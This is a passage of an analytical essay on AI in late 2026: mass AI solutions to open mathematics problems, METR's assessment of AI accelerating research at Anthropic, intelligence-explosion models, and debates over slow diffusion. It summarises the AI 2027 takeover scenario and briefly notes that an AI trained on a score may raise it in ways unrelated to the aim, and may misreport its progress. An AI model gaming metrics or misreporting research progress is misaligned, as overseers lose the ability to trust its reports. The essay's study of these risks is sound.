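Another challenge comes from AI research, which involves a lot of programming. Newsroom America reports that METR found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, a much larger effect than 30% more releases. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

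Narayanan and Kapoor are right that highly capable coding agents have not caused mass layoffs so far. Their stronger claim, that better AI could not cause them, rests on evidence from systems that still needed close supervision. In his keynote, Narayanan said more cautiously that the framework holds unless a future discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's effects very different from past ones. He also said he expects AI to be as transformative as the industrial revolution, so Genewein and colleagues were wrong to read the "normal technology" position as predicting effects no larger than those of the internet.

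Students have responded faster than employers. The National Student Clearinghouse reports that US undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, after falling about 7% the year before, although total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Graduate programmes in the field lost 27% of their students over the two years. Many graduate students come from abroad, so visa rules may explain part of that fall. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about demand, employers could be short of trained engineers around 2030 because too many teenagers believed the forecasts and chose other subjects.

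Programming therefore fits the transition view fairly well so far. AI's capability has grown very fast, but the amount of finished software has grown much less. Narayanan says the reorganisation of the industry, which he expects to take decades, has barely begun. But the evidence on output mostly predates the models of late 2026, and the speedup in METR's pilot suggests this evidence may already be out of date.

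### The mathematical results of 2026

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. About a year later, they were solving problems that had stumped professional mathematicians for generations. In August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems using about $2,000 of computing, according to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize.

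On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. This 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge guided the approach, but Anthropic's model Claude found much of the proof. On 4 December, according to GeekRadar, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which can be matched with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously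 but not smoothly.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tried to measure how unusual these months were. The essay ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for one year was four. The essay also tests the suspicion that AI mainly searches for counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general result. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of those that people had found over the past decade.

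By AI Impacts' method, this counts as a discontinuity. At the earlier rate, 32 results would have taken more than 34 years, so the jump is at least 33 years. That is well above the project's ten-year threshold, though its table of the largest jumps includes only those of a century or more. The measure has weaknesses, since nobody chose it in advance and papers most often mention old, clearly stated problems, which are also the ones AI companies want to solve for publicity.

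A steadily improving system could also produce such a burst. Mathematicians have usually already solved any well-known problem that an expert could finish in a few months, so most of those that remain are beyond experts' reach. AI would solve very few of them until it overtook the experts, and then it would solve many at about the same time. But the remaining problems still vary a great deal in difficulty, since OpenAI's model made no publishable progress on about nine in ten of those it attempted.

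The October results also count against one of Narayanan's arguments. In his July keynote, he said that AI seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections between distant fields that people associate with great discoveries. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses, Roman Sauer says that OpenAI's model solved two problems he thought could hardly be further apart by using one of his favourite tricks, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another area of mathematics. He calls the solutions "deeply creative".

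### How computers took over the checking

Human referees used to take years to check long proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. After several years of work, a panel of referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to write the proof in a form that a computer could check, which took until 2014.

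Many mathematicians now use a language called Lean to check proofs. An author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts the whole proof, nobody has to trust its author or even understand it. AI can now also write out the thousands of small steps that mathematicians normally leave to the reader, which used to be the most tedious part.

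Alpöge's first proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines long, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. By 25 November there was a version of 76,000 lines, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed with his own computer checks.

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. If a definition in Lean is slightly wrong, the computer may accept a valid proof of a different theorem. Reading the definitions and the final statement is usually far less work than reading the proof. Leech and colleagues noted that 42% of OpenAI's October results came with complete Lean proofs, but that nobody had yet compared their statements with the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three of its 372 results and repaired 14 others, and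 Leech and colleagues consider this normal for advanced mathematics.

The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open mathematics problems and invites anyone to direct an AI agent at one. It uses a proof checker instead of referees to determine whether a result counts. Only 1,939 of the problems are already stated in Lean, so people or AI will have to state the rest before a computer can check any answers to them.

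### What mathematicians still have to work out

Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, divides the work on a proof into five stages: generating it, verifying it, explaining it, publishing it and making it part of what later generations learn. According to *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026), he considers AI strong at generating proofs and improving quickly at verifying them, but he thinks the other three stages still need sustained human work.

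The explanations have fallen well behind the proofs. Henry Wilton, a contributor to Proofs and Prompts, cared about more than a dozen of the problems OpenAI solved in October. He found the quality of the papers wildly uneven and expected mathematicians to need months to check and digest them. He also objected that OpenAI had bypassed journals, named no authors and withheld information about how often its model had failed. A journal's approval matters less once a proof-checking program such as Lean has confirmed a proof, but editors also get authors to explain their ideas and cite the people they borrowed from.

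Credit is harder to assign. The Navier–Stokes announcement immediately set off an argument about how much people and machines had each contributed (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (Buckmaster, 2026) urges established mathematicians to protect students' and postdocs' ideas and to recognise their contributions. A student who shares a half-finished idea may now see somebody with a better model complete it that evening. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) calls a list of open problems "a bullseye painted on your field". If mathematicians respond by keeping their problems to themselves, they will lose one of the main ways they guide one another's work.

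Universities also used papers to decide whom to hire. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) observes that AI can produce a decent result within an hour, so a list of publications no longer proves much about its author. Etingof and Gerovitch want departments to rely more on talks, oral examinations and long mathematical conversations. Others have proposed giving extra weight in promotions to papers written without AI. *Math after AI* (Windows on Theory, 2026) asks whether such papers could cite theorems that AI had helped to prove. If not, their authors would soon have to ignore much of the subject. Etingof and Gerovitch's proposal seems more workable, though interviews take more staff time and may favour confident speakers.

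The most basic dispute is about what the proofs are for. On 11 September, Tao (2026) published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, signed by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself. They write that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn it. They worry that AI companies have made solving such problems the goal in itself, and that mass-produced answers could use up problems that would otherwise have led people to new ideas. They add that supervisors choose problems partly to develop students' skills, and that a machine's solution defeats this purpose.

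Other mathematicians are more hopeful. András Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics but sees no reason to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, finds his colleagues' public responses generally positive, even though they expect their daily work to change. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, says everyone in the field is about to learn how it feels to be unable to keep up, a feeling many students who gave up mathematics already knew.

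Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, gives the best practical reason to care about understanding: people who lack it cannot work out which questions to ask, so they cannot simply ask a machine for the answers they need. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expected useful applications if people came to understand the ideas in all 372 papers. He acknowledged that people could instead let AI do the understanding and applying as well. That would greatly weaken Cohn's practical argument, though people who value mathematics for its own sake would still object.

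In mathematics, unlike programming, the new capability produced finished results almost at once. OpenAI could settle hundreds of questions without needing customers, regulators or the agreement of the people who had posed them. Building the atomic bomb, unlike building nuclear power stations, was similarly independent of customers and regulators. But hiring committees, journals and doctoral programmes have had only a few months to consider the change and still have to decide how to respond. Many students now choosing thesis topics will finish under rules that have not yet been decided, because a doctorate takes about five years.

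## AI that does AI research

A company that builds AI can use each new model in its own research straight away, before anyone outside the company has access. It has no buyer to persuade, and the people who have to change how they work are programmers who already know the tool. An insurer that buys an AI system, by contrast, has to change its procedures, reassign staff and satisfy a regulator before its customers notice much difference. The delay between invention and use, which lasted decades for electric motors, is therefore shortest in AI research, and the threshold view is most plausible there.

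Salvaggio (2026) recalls in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Good's original 1965 argument was about an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. In the modern argument, even an AI that was good only at AI research could start an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI is on course to do most of this research within a few years, and that several years' progress might then take only months.

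### The laboratories as their own customers

Anthropic tracks how much of its research AI does by dividing the work of developing its models into 378 kinds of task and weighting each by the staff time it takes. In August 2026 Claude "led" more than 26% of this work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that other companies publish similar figures. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) cites Anthropic's figure alongside one from OpenAI. At the start of the summer, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most were using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day, and by the end of August this had risen to over $7,000.

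Heavier use of AI doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code per person by the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A more informative internal test measures how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But speeding up code, which a computer can score automatically, is a different kind of work from deciding which model to train next.

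### When improvement speeds itself up

Economists model the feedback with two numbers. The first, λ (lambda), is the return to research effort. It is usually below one because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling research effort raises the speed of progress by about 52%, since 2^0.6 is about 1.52. The second, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.4, then once AI is twice as good, the same research effort improves it at 76% of the earlier rate.

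As long as people do the research, the amount of research grows only when companies hire more researchers. If AI instead does all the research on a fixed number of computers, and the amount it does is proportional to the level of AI technology, A, then the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). With the numbers above, a doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 1.52 × 0.76, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 87% as long. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, the next doubling takes 115% as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

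| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a 1,000-fold improvement | Time for a million-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87% | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 0 | 100% | 10 years | 20 years |
| −0.2 | 115% | 20 years | 101 years |

Growth accelerates only when λ exceeds β, just as a nuclear chain reaction grows only when k exceeds one. In the top row, infinitely many doublings would take less than eight years in total. The acceleration would be hard to recognize at first, because the second doubling would take about ten and a half months instead of twelve, and an outsider could easily attribute the difference to luck or a good hire.

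### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence about this loop comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, staff numbers, AI use, and the computing power, or compute, used for training. The data covered unreleased models too, though METR did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

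METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had become about twice as fast, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

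When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent acceleration look larger than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

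METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought other causes had contributed to the first burst in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

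Readers cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders have to take this important finding largely on trust.

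Salvaggio describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. These are good reasons to want a second assessment by someone else, but METR did not simply repeat the company's own account. In August, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic still believed that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not doubled its speed.

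The benchmarks themselves are the larger weakness. They mostly contain tasks with clear answers, on which AI improves fastest, and Anthropic's models now do so well on many of them that the scores have little room to rise.

### From twice the progress to ten times the speed

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks its main result is more dramatic than it sounds. She argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by far more than that.

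The first step is to work out how much faster researchers must improve training methods for AI progress to double in speed. A model's capability depends on how much compute the company uses to train it and how good its training methods are. If each used to add one unit of progress a year, and compute still adds one, methods have to add three to double the total to four. They must therefore improve three times as fast. If methods had supplied two-thirds of the progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, which allows for some of the acceleration having other causes.

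Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. If compute follows its previous trend, discovering methods twice as fast takes four times as much labour. Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so help that doubled the pace at first would no longer be enough to do so several months later. Cotra therefore estimates that keeping the pace doubled would take roughly ten times as much labour, though she considers the figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about twelvefold.

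Tenfold here means that researchers would do everything ten times faster, including thinking, reading and talking to each other. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would duplicate work and spend much of their time coordinating. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a speedup in a similar way. AI gives a fourfold speedup if the company would value it as much as having technical staff who did four hours' work in every hour without it. According to the essay, it was very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was already that useful. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's estimate surprised people who followed the question closely.

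The weakest part of Cotra's calculation is the assumption about compute. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but a company whose researchers have more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once this extra compute is counted. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling the rate of progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour if compute is unchanged, but only three times as much if compute for experiments also triples.

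This seems right but incomplete, because AI would still be an indirect cause if its usefulness led Anthropic to buy the extra compute. Whether AI is a direct or indirect cause matters more for the future than for the past year. A loop that needs more compute at every step can go only as fast as the company can raise money and chipmakers can deliver chips, whereas Good's intelligence explosion would continue on existing hardware.

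### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, had asked in October whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional compute or human researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. In his model, an intelligence explosion requires both to improve quickly enough.

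An older argument in economics explains why AI must become more capable, as well as faster, to keep speeding up research. Aghion, Jones and Jones point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that whatever is essential but hard to improve can hold back growth, even if AI automates much of the work of producing ideas. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do the tasks that fill 80 of them. If it does those tasks ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days. If it does them instantly, the project still takes 20. Only AI that can take over some of the remaining tasks will shorten it further.

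Efficiency matters because the number of computers is fixed. If AI learns to do twice as many tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same machines across all of them. Greater efficiency lets the machines support more automated researchers, which has the same effect as population growth in an ordinary economy.

Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. If people were still needed for half the work, one doubling would cut their share to about 20% and a second would cut it to 8%. By his central estimate, capability is improving more than three times as fast as an explosion requires.

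AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the number of researchers at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. On these figures, each doubling of the total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Efficiency must at least double to supply the next doubling of effort without more people or machines, so efficiency gains only just sustain the loop.

Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of the runs. Only capability improved fast enough in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the runs, which is a more robust result. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest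 efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The rapid growth of time horizons, which gets most of the public attention, is surprisingly weak evidence about whether an explosion is coming. Knowing its exact rate would remove almost none of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's model, while knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45%. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, and Tadepalli's best data on efficiency growth end in November 2025, near the start of the acceleration that METR describes.

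The model omits the compute needed for experiments, and limits on that compute could prevent an explosion that the model allows. It also treats AI with better research judgment than any person as just a more efficient version of existing researchers, which may understate what such AI could do. Because the model always leaves some tasks to people, it cannot describe fully automated research, which is what most worries people who hold the threshold view.

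Other economists are more doubtful. Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, roughly estimates that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger. Wu also allows that AI could get better at the benchmarks used in AI research without getting better at most economically valuable work. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise point to diminishing returns, the problem that β represents.

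Ramez Naam, a futurist who was early in predicting how cheap solar power would become, drew on Wu's model to reach a blunter conclusion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that each further step takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to keep progress at its present rate. In a later essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would help dramatically, which is in effect a claim that λ is low.

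METR's assessment has greatly weakened Naam's September argument that there were no signs of acceleration. Naam's other arguments survive, since AI could double the pace of progress at a company that is also buying more compute and hiring more people, and the loop could still fade if the buying and hiring stopped. But Tadepalli estimates that the loop is close to the break-even point, while Naam estimates that it is far below. Because credible estimates differ this much, nobody should be confident that an explosion is impossible or that it has begun.

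### Can AI do the inventive part?

AI can speed up research before it can do the most inventive part alone. A scientist whose assistant can build any experiment in an afternoon will make faster progress even if the assistant never has a good idea. This would explain how Anthropic's pace could double while AI still needed people's help with the most important parts of model training. AI could not yet run the whole research process alone, but according to Bot Mutiny, the researchers METR interviewed saw signs that it might soon contribute more.

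Patel thinks the inventive part will matter less than it seems. He draws on mathematics, where AI solved famous problems before it showed much ability to ask deep questions or start new fields. He argues that skill at solving problems is worth more in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians mainly want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company will use a training trick that nobody understands as long as it works. Many advances in AI came from patiently combining existing ideas, which current models do well. Patel cites a friend's argument that researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

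*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers unconvinced readers. One said AI was nowhere near this good in his own job. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but replies that an AI that excelled only at AI research could still lead to better AI for everyone else. He imagines it achieving as much in a year as companies did between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

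A more serious objection is that the hard part of research is choosing what to measure, because a model trained to raise a score may raise it in ways unrelated to the original aim. Patel suggests scores that would be hard to cheat on, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. He also points out that researchers invented the transformer to improve translation and then found that it worked for many other tasks, so a method that succeeds on one test often helps with others.

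Critics also say that progress depends on data, which AI cannot think up. Patel replies with a study he helped fund, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement than better designs, but the data improved mostly through filtering text and generating artificial examples. AI researchers do this without being experts in medicine or law, so AI might learn to do it too.

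This answers the point about data well, but the point about measurement less well. How well a model predicts unseen text is a sound measure of the first stage of training, but companies then spend heavily on teaching models to be reliable, honest and useful over long tasks, and no comparable score exists for that stage. A company that let AI run its research would have to keep checking whether the progress the AI reported was real.

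### The AI 2027 scenario

The most detailed published account of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on building AI that can speed up AI research. In March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer, but these speed up its progress in algorithms only about fourfold, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding. By September a later system makes a year's worth of such progress every week, even though limited compute still delays experiments. Superintelligence follows within months. In one ending the companies keep racing and AI kills almost everyone, while in the other they slow down and people keep control.

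This scenario accounts for bottlenecks, which supporters of the transition view sometimes say such stories ignore. In it, an enormous increase in research labour produces a much smaller increase in progress, but an explosion still follows because the labour keeps growing. The real disagreement is about how quickly that happens.

Mowshowitz thinks the pace METR found is several months ahead of the scenario. He writes that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away by simple extrapolation, but that the companies could stop or be stopped, the estimates could be wrong, and bottlenecks could still appear. Cotra thinks METR's report, taken at face value, points to much earlier dates than most outside researchers, including those who wrote the scenario, had projected. Her simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

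Mowshowitz and Cotra both work from METR's assessment of one company, Anthropic, and Patel lists it first among his evidence. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than similar conclusions drawn from separate data would be. If AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration turned out to be 40% instead of 80%, all three would have to revise their forecasts in the same direction.

### From delegated tasks to an explosion

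Narayanan distinguishes four things that people often confuse in this debate: AI doing individual research tasks, AI running the whole research process, faster progress, and an explosion. He argues that evidence for one is not evidence for the next, and that bottlenecks outside the research process would remain even if AI ran all of it.

The evidence from late 2026 mostly supports distinguishing AI that does individual research tasks from AI that runs the whole research process. AI already does a large share of the tasks but, judging by METR's assessment, does not run the whole process. Progress at Anthropic has probably sped up, but whether an intelligence explosion can follow depends on quantities, such as efficiency growth, that nobody has measured well. A forecast of superintelligence based only on the share of code that AI writes therefore leaves out most of the argument.

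But the four steps do not have to happen in order. Anthropic's progress appears to have sped up while people still made the important decisions, so acceleration did not require full automation. In Tadepalli's model, even an explosion can begin before AI does all the research, if the share left to people shrinks quickly enough. Opponents of the threshold view therefore cannot assume that an unfinished step will prevent the later ones.

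The outside bottlenecks differ in strength. Chip factories take years to build, which limits any loop that depends on more compute. A new drug has to go through trials in people, however quickly AI designs it. Proofs, software and attacks on computer systems need much less from the outside world. An intelligence explosion could therefore have large effects in some fields while hospitals and courts were still using the previous year's models.

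The economist Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, has come to doubt that an intelligence explosion is the right thing to argue about. When introducing Naam's essay, he wrote that AI is improving so fast that it will look godlike by 2040 whether or not an explosion happens in 2027. He may be right about 2040, but the dates matter a great deal to everyone who has to prepare. American states took decades to agree that every driver needed a licence. Thirteen years would be a short time for that sort of work, and one year would be almost no time at all.

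## How AI is spreading through the economy, and what slows it

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's economic and social effects will take decades to arrive, even if the technology itself improves quickly. They intend "normal" as this prediction, a description of today's AI and advice on how to treat it.

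### The case for slow diffusion

The argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, depends on separating four stages that people often merge. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads, and organisations, laws and habits change to suit it. In the slides, each stage has its own evidence and limits on speed.

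| Stage | Example | Evidence of progress | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps users | Unreliability, and the need to learn from real use |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps for themselves | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
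| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Self-driving cars show the limit on products most clearly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, taught itself chess in a few hours because it could play against itself on a computer. Developers of self-driving cars had to learn on real roads, where mistakes can kill people, so they could make each round of testing only somewhat larger than the last. The process took more than two decades.

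The risk of serious errors also slows adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. They attribute this largely to safety, because it is hard to anticipate how a complicated model will behave. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

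Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of these limits lie outside the AI. For example, a hospital's liability rules do not loosen because a model has designed a better successor. They concluded in 2025 that AI's effects would be slow even if its methods improved arbitrarily fast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. Testing it therefore requires evidence about how AI is used rather than what it can do.

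In a footnote to the guide, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan made this an explicit exception to the framework in a keynote that the pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, published in July 2026. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The newer position is easier to defend, but it gives up a good deal of the original argument, because recursive self-improvement would not need to be an exception if the outside limits were as strong as the 2025 essay suggested.

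### Who sets the pace?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who helped write *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious users, but that the most aggressive ones would determine how fast AI spread. A doctor can get a chatbot's opinion of a treatment plan just by typing it in, without the meetings, contract and staff training a hospital needs to adopt a sepsis tool.

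The two sides cite very different figures for how many doctors use AI. Alexander mentions a study in which 76% used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys probably defined use differently or reached different kinds of doctors, and the gap is so wide that neither figure is strong evidence of how common use is.

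Alexander also argues that AI could transform the world even if only AI companies, governments and armed forces adopted it quickly. This is a gap in the case for slow diffusion. One determined government was enough to build the atomic bomb, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that AI companies already use their own models to work faster. His evidence about governments and armed forces is weaker. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week, and the US Defense Department had signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Neither figure shows how much government or the military depended on AI.

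Alexander points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the twenty years that self-driving cars took may reflect how much data AI needed, which could fall. *Lab vs. Life*, another analysis of the essay, raises the possibility that AI could learn general skills from programming and then need much less feedback in other fields. Needing less data and feedback would ease the limit on products but do little about the limits on adoption, because a car that learned to drive in an afternoon would still need insurance and a regulator's permission.

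Other critics in 2026 attacked the comparison with electricity. They argued that earlier technologies gave people better tools, while AI can increasingly do the thinking that directs the tools. Slow adoption would then be evidence about institutions, not about how different AI is. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* similarly objects that machines able to automate most human work would be highly abnormal. These critics are right that the word "normal" is misleading, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. But a hospital's legal review can delay even a technology unlike any other.

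One of the essay's predictions is now close to a clear test. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because people were already near the limit of what anyone could predict. Alexander saw no reason to put the limit at the human level. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest. Ben Wilson of Metaculus also compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from about 20 in spring 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about the limit if AI stays level with the professionals, but they will soon be proved wrong if it keeps improving at anything like that rate.

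### From trying AI to reorganising around it

Most disagreements about whether AI is spreading quickly come from counting different things. A very large number of people have at least tried it. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from more than 800 million in October 2025, and Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users soon afterwards. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in its first two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor had played this down by noting that it took about another year to reach 200 million. The later figures suggest that the slowdown was temporary.

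The guide makes a better point about how much people use AI's new abilities, which is that "deployment is not diffusion". OpenAI can release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after it released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. The guide also explains why AI seems to spread faster than it does. People who adopted the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to the idea while they waited for computers to become cheaper. People now have to decide about each new use of AI as soon as they hear of it, even if they usually decide against it.

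Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of individuals surveyed in November 2025 used generative AI for their jobs, while only about 18% of firms used AI at all. Both figures can be right because large firms employ most people and use AI more, and because some workers use it without any decision by their employer. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that the 18% rose to 32% when they weighted firms by number of employees. About 117,000 businesses, roughly a tenth of those asked, answered the US Census Bureau survey behind the firm figures.

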